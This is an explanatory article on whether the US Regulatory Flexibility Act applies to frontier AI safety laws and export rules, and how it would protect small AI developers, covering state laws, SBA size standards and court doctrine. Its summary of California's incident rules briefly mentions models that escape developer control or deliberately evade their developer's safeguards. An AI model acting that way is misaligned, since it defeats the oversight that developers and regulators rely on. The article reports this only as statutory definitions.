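# The Regulatory Flexibility Act and barriers to entry from frontier AI rules

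## What are frontier AI rules, and why ask what they do to small developers?

A frontier AI rule is a legal duty on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report serious incidents to a government office. The Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA) is a 1980 US law that requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, small nonprofits and small local governments, and to consider less burdensome alternatives. The RFA has hardly applied to frontier AI so far because no general federal frontier AI rule is in force. But a bill before Congress would create one, and a standing objection to such rules is that they would burden startups and leave the market to a few very large companies. Congress wrote the RFA to address roughly the same complaint about regulation in general.

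### Frontier models and training compute

*What is California's AI safety law?*, from the think tank Brookings, describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and people reuse across many applications. Some handle only text, while others also handle images and sound. The frontier moves as the technology improves, which is awkward for legislators, who have to set a threshold that companies can check themselves against.

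Most of the laws draw that line with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training means running huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, a little at a time. Each adjustment takes a predictable amount of multiplying and adding. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

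training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California and New York. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to train the model, so a developer who wants to finish in three months needs more than 30,000 such chips. The computation used for later modifications also counts towards a model's total, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

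Compute appeals to rule-writers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it. However, compute is only a proxy for capability.

### What the rules require

The state laws centre on the safety framework, a public document in which a developer describes how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped somebody build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. In New York, the framework must cover the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must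 review the framework every year and follow it, and New York's Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

The rules address both testing and security through this document. Neither California nor New York prescribes particular tests, so the developer chooses its method and must stand by it publicly. Security here mainly means protecting a model's unreleased weights (the trained parameters), since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

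A second group of duties applies when certain events occur. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company, and the largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also notify the state after a critical safety incident. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists what counts as such an incident in California, including a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to notify California and 72 hours to notify New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York requires the largest developers to register every two years, help pay for the office that supervises them,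 and send that office quarterly summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

Independent audits and pre-release review go further because they involve an outsider. In an audit, a third party checks the developer's compliance, while in pre-release review, a government examines the model before the public can use it. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Future of Privacy Forum notes that its successor left them out.

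### Where such rules exist in December 2026

Three states have frontier AI laws. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature has since amended to be closer to California's law, becomes enforceable in January 2027. Both laws impose their heavier duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is much broader. It regulates many risky uses of AI as well as the models, and its compute threshold for the strictest duties on models is a tenth of California's. The US federal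 government has a voluntary framework but no general binding rule.

The federal framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability rather than on training compute. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorises a mandatory licence. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so an outsider can hardly estimate what taking part would cost a small company.

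A binding federal rule would most likely need a statute. The closest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

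These laws may affect small developers even though they apply to very few companies. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But any company that hopes to compete with those has to cross the same thresholds as it grows. Brookings also reports that some venture capital investors worry that customers and funders will come to expect the same paperwork from startups that no law covers.

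### What the Regulatory Flexibility Act is for

Congress passed the RFA because it thought that agencies had been writing rules for large organisations and applying them unchanged to small ones. It found that uniform requirements had imposed disproportionate legal, accounting and consulting costs on small organisations, sometimes when small firms had not caused the problem. It also found that unnecessary regulations "create entry barriers in many industries". These findings appear at the start of the law, as reproduced in *Regulatory Flexibility Act* from the Office of Advocacy, an independent watchdog for small firms within the Small Business Administration (SBA). The Act protects small businesses, nonprofits that are independently owned and not dominant in their field, and local governments with fewer than 50,000 people. An agency must estimate a rule's effect on these groups, look for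 ways to soften it and explain its choice, unless it can certify that the effect will be slight. The Act does not change the legal standards that otherwise govern the agency's decision, so an agency that has done the analysis and given its reasons may still adopt the burdensome version.

The RFA binds only federal agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes Congress and the states. California, New York and Illinois therefore did not have to do such an analysis before passing their laws, and Congress would not have to do one before passing the FRONTIER Act. The duty would arise later, if a federal department proposed regulations to implement a statute. An analyst can still ask the RFA's questions about a state law or a bill, and for now that is the only way to apply them to existing frontier AI rules.

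### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

The Act's findings mention entry barriers without defining them, and economists have never agreed on a definition. The disagreement goes back to Joe Bain and George Stigler. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) compares their definitions. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as any advantage over potential entrants that lets established sellers persistently keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. Stigler's 1968 definition is narrower, covering only production costs that a firm seeking to enter an industry must bear and firms already in it do not.

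Bain found that industries with large economies of scale and heavy capital requirements also tended to have high profits, and he counted both features as barriers to entry. Stigler disagreed. In his view, expensive equipment doesn't unfairly keep out newcomers who can buy it at the same price as everyone else. The cost of a frontier training run is this kind of capital requirement.

A safety audit shows what turns on the choice. Suppose that every frontier developer must pay an outside auditor $2 million a year (an invented figure, like the others in this example), and that serving one subscriber costs any developer $100 a year. An established company with 50 million subscribers spreads the audit at four cents a head. A newcomer that can realistically hope for 100,000 subscribers has to recover $20 from each, and breaks even only at a price of $120. In general, with *p* for the price, *c*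 for the cost of serving a customer, *F* for the cost of the audit and *q* for the number of customers that an entrant can expect, entry pays only if

*p* ≥ *c* + *F*/*q*

The established companies can therefore charge almost $120 for a service that costs them $100.04, and no newcomer of that size will find it worthwhile to undercut them. This makes the audit a barrier to entry in Bain's sense.

The audit does not appear to be a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense, because the newcomer pays the same $2 million as everybody else. Their costs are identical at any given number of subscribers. The newcomer's disadvantage comes from having few subscribers, not from paying more for its audit.

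An audit requirement might still be a barrier to entry by Stigler's definition if the definition takes past costs into account. The Chilean competition-law centre CentroCompetencia notes a debate over whether Stigler meant costs that established firms do not bear now or costs that they have never borne. The leading AI companies built their first products and won their first customers before any law required an audit, but a newcomer would have to pay for audits during its early, loss-making years. The case would be much clearer if the rule also exempted models already on the market, since the incumbents would then be avoiding a cost today.

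The Bain half of the example also rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the newcomer cannot quickly win over the incumbents' customers. McAfee and Mialon argue that economies of scale deter entry only where switching is costly for customers. A newcomer that could expect 50 million subscribers would pay the same four cents per subscriber as its rivals. The second is that the incumbents don't undercut one another. Carlton (2004) challenges Bain on this point in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, arguing that the number of firms in a market does not determine the price, because a few firms may compete fiercely while many collude.

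Carlton also objects to Stigler's definition. He imagines a government that allows only 100 firms in an industry and lets anyone buy one of the 100 licences on an open market. Every firm pays the going price, so there is no barrier under Stigler's definition, even though the government has restricted entry. The U.S. delegation to the OECD described a similar real case in its note for the *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), involving state proposals to let only lawyers supervise the closing of house sales. Established and new firms would face the same licensing requirement, but it would shut out cheaper non-lawyers who wanted to offer only that service. Bain's broader definition is therefore more useful for judging a regulation, and the delegation's note found that American courts were generally closer to it too. Stigler's narrower definition is still useful for spotting rules that explicitly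 treat newcomers worse.

Carlton advises arguing less about the label "barrier to entry" and asking instead how an industry will behave over the next several years. McAfee and Mialon use the term "antitrust" barrier for a cost that delays entry and so leaves the public worse off, even if the entrant eventually arrives. A leading AI model can lose its place within months, so a delay of a year or two may do much of the harm of outright exclusion.

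A frontier AI rule raises the questions of who bears its cost and whether it harms competition. The RFA mainly addresses the first, and the answers can differ. A rule might ruin a dozen tiny firms that were never going to challenge the leaders, without changing prices or choice. Or it might exempt every small firm in the country and still hold back the one well-funded challenger big enough to compete with the leaders.

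## When does the Regulatory Flexibility Act apply, and what must an agency do?

The Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA) applies when a federal agency must propose a rule and take comments before adopting it. That requirement usually comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, but the RFA also applies when "any other law" requires a general notice of proposed rulemaking, according to the text published by the SBA Office of Advocacy. The RFA covers some interpretations of tax law as well. Under the APA's standard procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, lets the public respond, and then publishes a final version with its reasons. The RFA requires the agency to analyze the effects on small entities for both the proposal and the final rule.

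The Act therefore requires no analysis when an agency may lawfully issue a rule without proposing it first, even if the rule would put every small AI developer in the country out of business.

### From certification to the final analysis

An agency that must publish a proposed rule can avoid the analysis by certifying, under section 605(b), that it expects no "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". The agency head publishes the certification with the proposed or final rule, along with a statement of its factual basis, and sends both to the Chief Counsel for Advocacy, who runs the Office of Advocacy. Congress did not define "significant" or "substantial", so agencies choose their own numerical tests.

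The Government Accountability Office's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025), a report by the body that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies certified 73% of a sample of rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and so did no further analysis of them under the Act. The auditors also examined four agencies in detail and concluded that they generally met the Act's requirements. The SBA Office of Advocacy objected to the whole review. In its *Statement of Actions Taken in Response to GAO Report Number GAO-25-106950* (2025), its chief counsel told Congress how the auditors should have done it. In January 2026 the office published its own study of Biden-era rules, with "Unlawful Disregard" in the title.

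If a frontier AI rule covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the agency could state the factual basis in a paragraph. It would list the covered developers, check them against the SBA's size standards and most likely report that none is small.

An agency that cannot certify must write an initial regulatory flexibility analysis and publish it, or a summary, with the proposed rule. Under section 603, the agency must explain why it is acting, what it wants to achieve and what legal authority it has. It must also estimate, where feasible, how many small entities the rule will apply to, and describe what they would have to report and what professional skills they would need to do so. The agency must identify overlapping federal rules but not state laws, so it could leave out that a small developer already files similar reports in California and New York. If the effects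 cannot be reliably quantified, section 607 lets the agency describe them in words.

The agency must also describe any significant alternatives that would achieve the statute's aims at less cost to small entities. Section 603(c) gives examples: different requirements or deadlines, simpler reporting, performance standards in place of design standards, and full or partial exemptions. A frontier AI rule might give small developers 30 days instead of 15 to report an incident, or let them file a short standard form instead of a long safety framework. It might also replace a design standard, which prescribes means such as a guard patrol around the data centre, with a performance standard, which prescribes a result such as weights that no outsider can copy. A small developer that rents its computers may be unable to post guards but might still be able to show that its weights are secure.

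Section 604 requires the agency to issue a final analysis with the final rule. In it, the agency must answer the significant comments on its initial analysis, respond to anything the Chief Counsel filed, and give its factual, policy and legal reasons for rejecting each significant alternative. In an emergency, such as a serious AI incident, the agency could waive the initial analysis. It could also delay the final analysis for up to 180 days after publishing the rule, but the rule would lapse if the agency missed that deadline.

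Three agencies must consult small entities before they publish an initial analysis: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under section 609, the agency tells the Chief Counsel what it is planning, and the Chief Counsel has 15 days to name people who can represent the affected firms. A panel of federal officials then collects their advice and reports within 60 days. The Commerce Department, which has written the federal export rules on AI, does not have to follow this procedure. It would still have to give small entities some opportunity to take part in a rulemaking that significantly affected them, but a public hearing or direct notice might be enough.

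Section 610 requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that have a significant effect on small entities, and to consider, among other things, how much technology has changed. AI can change a lot in ten years. In December 2016, researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### Court review

Small entities gained the right to sue over an agency's compliance only in 1996, when Congress added court review for some of the Act's provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2021). Section 611 generally gives them one year from the final rule to sue. They can challenge a certification, the final analysis or a failure to carry out the ten-year review. They cannot bring a separate challenge to the initial analysis or to the work of a small-business panel.

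A court that finds a violation orders the agency to correct it. The court may send the rule back and suspend enforcement against small entities, unless it finds that continued enforcement is in the public interest. The rule can still bind everyone else in the meantime. But courts do not review whether the agency picked the alternative least burdensome for small firms. In *United States Cellular v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the final regulatory flexibility analysis as a purely procedural duty, which an agency meets by making a reasonable, good-faith effort.

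The right to sue under the Act also belongs only to small entities. A well-funded AI company with a thousand engineers would probably have no claim, even if a rule badly damaged a realistic chance of catching up with the leading companies.

### Rules that escape the Act

The Act does not cover statutes, and the APA exempts several kinds of agency action from notice and comment. These include general statements of policy, most interpretations of existing law, and rules that involve a military or foreign-affairs function. An agency can also skip the notice for good cause, if it finds that a comment period would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

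Two Commerce Department rules published consecutively in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January show how different exempt rules can be. One removed 1980s instructions on using official mail to help find missing children. The instructions still named a contact person who had died. The department found good cause to skip the comment period because the change was uncontroversial, so it did no RFA analysis.

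The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the other rule, which changed US policy on selling advanced AI chips to China. Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. BIS did not need good cause, because section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements. It drew the same conclusion about the RFA: "no regulatory flexibility analysis is required, and none has been prepared."

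A separate law did require BIS to estimate the paperwork. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling in total. The estimate leaves out the fee for the independent laboratory that must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. If enough small exporters were affected, an RFA analysis would have had to describe the testing requirement and look for cheaper alternatives.

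### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS had used the same statute a year earlier for a rule on frontier models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion rule) required a licence to export a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if the model was trained with 10^26 operations or more. (A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published.) BIS said it would refuse licences by default except for the United States' closest allies and partners, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). The rule also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with some exceptions.

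The Federal Register (2025) classes the document as an "interim final rule" with a request for comments. An interim final rule takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. This one took effect on 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced it, and comments were due by 15 May. BIS also made 15 May the date for complying with most of the rule, to give companies time to study it and respond, according to the preamble in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies could therefore object before they had to comply with most of the rule, and BIS received 67 comments. But the RFA's requirements depend on whether the law required BIS to publish a proposal, and it did not, so BIS had no duty under the Act to count the small firms affected, suggest lighter terms for them or explain why it had rejected any.

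That matters because an RFA analysis would probably have picked out some of the rule's details. One exception let exporters ship modest quantities without a licence, up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips per customer per year. This resembles the small-scale exemptions that agencies must consider under section 603, but the exception did not cover sales through distributors, some of which are presumably small businesses. Another part of the rule let approved data-centre operators build in many countries without applying for a licence each time. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, lists the conditions, which included a yearly security attestation from an accredited outside assessor, a chip count twice a year, windowless server rooms, and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

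Most of those costs would vary little between a large cloud company and a small one. Wiley expected the largest American cloud companies to be the main initial recipients of the broadest approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that the exceptions took effect immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them. Still, BIS had national-security reasons for strict conditions, and a full analysis might have left every condition in place.

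The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers in late February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The law did not require BIS to propose the original rule before issuing it, so section 604 requires no final analysis for a follow-up issued under the same exemption.

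### The federal actions of June 2026

The RFA did not apply to the executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for the voluntary framework on early government access to models. The RFA uses the APA's definition of an agency, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA. Agency officials then wrote the framework, but a programme that developers are free to decline needs no notice and comment because it imposes no legal duty. The National Security Agency's central role would also give the government a plausible claim to the military exemption.

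The argument is harder to make if developers cannot really decline. Courts sometimes treat a supposed policy statement as a rule when an agency applies it as binding. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) contends that the framework and the government's other actions amount to a licensing system in practice. A small developer who wanted an RFA analysis would first have to persuade a court that the framework was binding, and then overcome the military exemption.

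Lawfare reports that one of those other actions came on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. The export-control statute let the department act without notice and comment, so the RFA did not apply. Anthropic is also much too large to be a small entity. Some small firms may have built products on the two models and had to find a replacement for nearly three weeks, but the RFA did not require the department to find out how many.

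### Why agencies count only the firms that a rule regulates

The department probably would not have counted those small firms even if it had been required to propose its action and take comments. Courts read the RFA as covering only the small entities that a rule itself regulates, not those it affects through prices, suppliers or customers. The D.C. Circuit developed this reading, known as the direct-effects doctrine, in a series of cases.

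*Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985) concerned a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rule that let electric utilities include part of the cost of unfinished power plants in their rates. Small cooperatives that bought wholesale power from the utilities expected higher bills and argued that FERC should have analysed the rule's effect on them. FERC had certified the rule on the ground that few of the utilities it regulated were small, and the court upheld the certification.

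The court relied on what Congress required in the initial analysis. An agency has to estimate the number of small entities "to which the proposed rule will apply" and describe the reporting duties of those subject to it. It would be odd to require this analysis because of effects on entities outside the rule when the analysis doesn't have to cover them. The court also worried that, because almost every rule changes some price, an agency that had to trace each change through the economy would never know where to stop.

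The cooperatives won on a different point, though. They feared a price squeeze, in which a utility charges a small rival more for wholesale power while keeping its own retail prices low. The court sent the rule back because FERC had not properly considered that danger. An agency may therefore have to consider harm to competition under the statute it administers, even where the RFA does not require it.

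*American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999) concerned national air-quality standards for ozone and fine particles. Small businesses would eventually pay for some of the clean-up, but the states would decide which polluters had to cut their emissions. The court held that the standards regulated small businesses only indirectly, so EPA could certify. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), EPA had tightened the limits on plants that burned hazardous waste, which raised disposal charges for small businesses that produced the waste. The court refused to count those businesses, and warned that doing so would turn every rulemaking into a huge exercise in economic modelling.

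The doctrine has a limit, as *Aeronautical Repair Station Association v. FAA* (2007) shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required drug and alcohol tests for people who maintain aircraft, including the employees of contractors and subcontractors. It argued that it was regulating only the airlines. The court disagreed because the rule also imposed duties on the contractors, and it ordered the FAA to do the analysis.

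Under these cases, an agency writing a frontier AI rule would not have to analyze its effects on most of the small firms in the debate. A startup that pays more for access to a model because the developer has passed on the cost of an audit would be like the waste producers in *Cement Kiln*. A federal agency that set broad safety goals and left the states to choose who must meet them could rely on *American Trucking*. A small testing company would have a better case if the rule required its own staff to pass background checks, as the mechanics had to pass drug tests.

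Potential entrants are in the weakest position. A company that plans to train a frontier model in three years is not subject to the rule today. If it gives up the plan because of the rule, it never will be, and the agency will never count it. Yet Congress listed barriers to entry among its reasons for passing the Act.

Critics also point out that section 605(b) mentions an impact on small entities without saying that the rule must regulate them, and they argue that the doctrine rewards agencies for regulating through intermediaries. The Office of Advocacy has long advised agencies to analyse foreseeable indirect effects anyway, as a matter of good policy. The court's practical worry is still serious, because indirect effects can help small entities as well as hurt them. A costly duty on the largest AI developers might raise prices for the startups that buy from them while helping the startups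 that compete with them. Counting only the first effect would give a worse picture than counting neither.

### The Office of Advocacy and the reform bills

Congress created the Office of Advocacy in 1976, before the RFA existed. The President appoints its chief counsel, subject to Senate confirmation. Under a 2002 executive order, agencies must send the office draft rules that may significantly affect small entities, and the office trains agency staff in the RFA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy*. The office can comment on a rule and file a brief in court, but it cannot block the rule.

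It is hard to say how much difference this makes. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *First Year Report*, on the first year of President Trump's second term, lists 35 comment letters and 25 roundtables, and credits the office with changing 23 regulations. It also puts the year's savings for small businesses at $110 billion, but that figure includes savings from the administration's wider deregulation. The office's annual report on RFA compliance for an earlier year, under President Biden, comes closer to measuring what the RFA process itself achieves, because it counted only the relief that followed from the office's own objections during rulemaking. That relief came to roughly $91 million, according to the think tank American Action Forum's *A Worrisome Regulatory Trend Continues for Small Businesses*.

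On AI, the SBA Office of Advocacy has mostly held meetings and published research. It announced a Small Entity Artificial Intelligence Executive Order Roundtable for 5 February 2026, four months before the June order. The week before, it had scheduled a discussion of what keeps small medical practices from adopting AI, according to its *HHS Request for Information* (2026). It also published a paper in September 2025 on how small firms are catching up with large ones in using AI. In this work, the office treats small businesses mainly as customers for AI. It has also addressed barriers to entry in general, holding a roundtable in April 2025 and then sending comments to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to its *Advocacy Files Comments on DOJ's and FTC's Requests for Information* (2025).

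Two bills would require agencies to consider a rule's indirect effects as well as its direct ones. H.R. 421, the Small Business Regulatory Flexibility Improvements Act, would cover indirect effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", according to PolicyRisk's *Small Business Regulatory Flexibility Improvements Act*. It would also widen the RFA's definition of a rule and strengthen the Office of Advocacy. A House committee reported the bill on 10 June 2025, the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *Small Business Regulatory Flexibility Improvements Act* (2025). The second bill, the Prove It Act, would add indirect costs to the analysis. It had not become law by February 2026, when the small-business lobby NFIB called for its passage in *Strengthening the Regulatory Flexibility Act will reduce regulatory burdens on small business* (2026) and described a letter from more than 70 trade associations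 asking Congress to strengthen the RFA.

Either bill would give startups that buy access to models a much stronger claim to be considered in the analysis of a frontier AI rule. Future developers would be harder to account for, because an agency can survey the customers of an existing model but would have to guess which companies might otherwise have trained a new one. Export controls might stay outside the analysis even if one of the bills passed, because a separate statute exempts them from notice and comment.

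## Which AI developers count as small, and what have agencies found?

To apply the RFA to a frontier AI rule, an agency has to know which of the developers it regulates are small. The RFA uses the Small Business Act's definition of a small business, which must be independently owned and operated and not dominant in its field. Congress left the numerical limits to the SBA, which sets a ceiling on revenue or staff for nearly every industry. The ceilings for technology firms don't count money raised from investors, so a lab with a few dozen researchers and billions of dollars in the bank can qualify as a small business.

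### How the SBA measures a firm

The SBA sets size ceilings for small businesses by industry, using the numerical codes of the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026) counts about 102 ceilings across roughly 978 industries. The highest current ceilings are $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees. For revenue ceilings, the SBA averages most firms' revenue over the past five years, and for employee ceilings it averages staff over 24 months. Because a five-year average rises slowly, a fast-growing company can still count as small for some time after its sales pass the ceiling.

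When the SBA measures a firm's size, it also counts the firm's affiliates, both American and foreign. The SBA's *Small Business Size Standards* (2026), a notice on its methods, explains that Congress required a small business to be independently owned and operated, so a firm's size has to include the companies tied to it by control. Two firms are affiliates if one has the power to control the other, or if a third party has the power to control both. Owning half of the voting shares is enough for control, and a smaller stake can be enough if it is much larger than anyone else's or gives its owner a veto over ordinary business decisions.

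Affiliation matters for AI labs because some of them take money from cloud companies and chip makers. If a cloud company holds 10% of the votes in a 40-person lab and has no veto, the lab still has 40 employees for the SBA's purposes. If the cloud company holds half the votes, the lab must also count the cloud company's whole workforce and is no longer small. If a venture capital fund controls the lab, the lab would normally have to count the staff of the other companies the fund controls. An agency rarely knows how a private lab has divided its shares and vetoes, so it would have to ask.

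### Which industry is a model developer in?

A company that trains and sells AI models can fit into more than one industry. It resembles a software publisher if it sells chatbot subscriptions, and a provider of computing infrastructure if other businesses send requests to models on its servers. A lab that has released nothing is mainly a research firm. The table shows the current size ceilings and the much higher ones that the SBA proposed on 20 August 2026. The computing infrastructure figures come from the law firm Schwabe's *SBA Proposed Size Standards*, and the rest from Mayer Brown.

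| Industry | Ceiling now | Proposed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishing (513210) | $47 million | 3,600 employees |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and hosting (518210) | $40 million | $402 million |
| Custom programming, systems design and related services (5415) | $34 million to $37 million | $531 million |
| Research in the physical, engineering and life sciences (541715) | 1,000 employees | 2,800 employees |

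Whether a developer counts as small can depend on which industry code is used. A company that sells nothing in its first two years, then $10 million, $50 million and $150 million in the next three, has average annual sales of $42 million over the five years. It would be small as a software publisher but not as a provider of computing infrastructure. As a research firm, it would be small if it had no more than 1,000 employees, regardless of its sales.

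The SBA's proposal would classify many more AI companies as small. Comments closed on 21 September, and the current ceilings apply until the SBA issues a final rule. The proposed $531 million ceiling for programming and systems design firms would overlap with the revenue range that state AI laws treat as large, so a developer with $510 million in revenue could be a large frontier developer in California and a small business under the SBA's standard.

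The SBA would measure software publishers by number of employees instead of revenue, partly because head counts fluctuate less, according to Mayer Brown. A publisher with $20 billion in revenue and 3,500 employees would then fall under the size ceiling. The SBA intends its ceilings to reflect how large a firm must be to dominate its industry, but head count is a poor guide to dominance in a business where a few thousand people can serve hundreds of millions of customers.

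### Four invented developers

Four invented developers show how the present definitions work.

| Developer | Description | Small under the RFA today? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A lab with no sales, 40 staff and $2 billion from investors | Yes as a research firm, unless a large company controls it |
| B | A company with $30 million in yearly revenue and 120 staff | Yes, under every code above |
| C | The AI lab of a private nonprofit university | Probably, as part of a small nonprofit |
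| D | A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue | No |

B is clearly small if it has no large affiliates, because it is below even the $34 million ceiling. D is clearly not small. It could qualify today only as a research firm with 1,000 employees or fewer, and a company that takes in $20 billion a year from customers is not mainly a research firm.

A has 40 staff and could grow to 25 times its size before it reached the ceiling for research firms. It could still exceed the revenue ceiling for software publishers, which is $47 million, because the SBA counts interest as receipts, though not investors' money. If A kept the whole $2 billion in the bank at 4%, it would earn $80 million a year in interest. Spending most of the money on chips would bring it back under the ceiling. An agency would probably class A as a research firm, since it sells nothing, and the revenue ceiling would then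 not apply.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a real lab of this kind. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors in the latest round valued it at $32 billion. Press reports at the time gave it about 20 employees and no product. Even if its staff has grown tenfold since then, it would still have far fewer than 1,000 employees. Its reported investors include Alphabet and Nvidia, so an agency would have to check whether either has enough control over the lab to count as an affiliate.

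The SBA's size standards can count such a company as small, which may seem absurd, but the SBA designed them to decide who can compete for certain government contracts and loans. For most industries, revenue or staff is a reasonable way to decide that. Under the RFA, an agency may adopt a definition that suits its own work better, such as one that counts the money a lab has raised, but it must first consult the Office of Advocacy and take public comments.

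### Universities and other nonprofits

C falls under the Act's separate test for nonprofits, which requires only that the organization be independent and not dominant in its field, with no limit on revenue, staff or endowment. A university lab usually isn't a separate legal entity, so the agency would assess the university as a whole. No single private university dominates American higher education, so even one with a $50 billion endowment can be a small entity under the plain words of the Act.

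A public university, including any AI lab it runs, usually cannot be a small entity, because the small governments that the Act protects include cities, counties, school districts and special districts but not states. Stanford could be a small entity, for example, but the University of California, Berkeley could not. A community college that belongs to a small local district might qualify.

Agencies can also soften this result. The Education Department has sometimes used student enrolment to decide which colleges are small, and an agency writing a frontier AI rule could take comments on a similar measure, such as a university's research budget. A commercial developer with a nonprofit parent can't use the nonprofit definition, because the company that trains the models is a business and has to meet a size standard to count as small.

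### The 2024 reporting proposal

These definitions came closest to a real test on 11 September 2024, when BIS proposed requiring developers to report very large training runs. President Biden had called for the reports in Executive Order 14110. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence. Unlike BIS's export rules, this one went through notice and comment, so the RFA applied.

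BIS set out two triggers for the duty in the Federal Register (2024). The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the second was acquiring a fast-networked computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that peak takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision developers commonly use for training. At peak speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

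Anyone who did either of these things, or planned to within six months, would have to email BIS every quarter. BIS would then ask about the developer's security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities). The developer would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. If it then had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters.

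BIS certified that its proposal would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, so it did no regulatory flexibility analysis. It chose NAICS 518, the group for computing infrastructure, as "the most apt code". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It reasoned that small entities do not typically have access to that much computing power. It estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

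This argument hardly relied on the industry code. BIS quoted the highest ceilings for any industry, $47 million and 1,500 employees, instead of the ceiling for computing infrastructure, which is now $40 million. It did not compare any company with those ceilings. It also did not name the companies it had in mind, which would have been difficult because the Defense Production Act generally keeps survey answers confidential. But in January 2024 BIS had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to, so it presumably had a list and could have published how many of those companies were small without identifying any of them.

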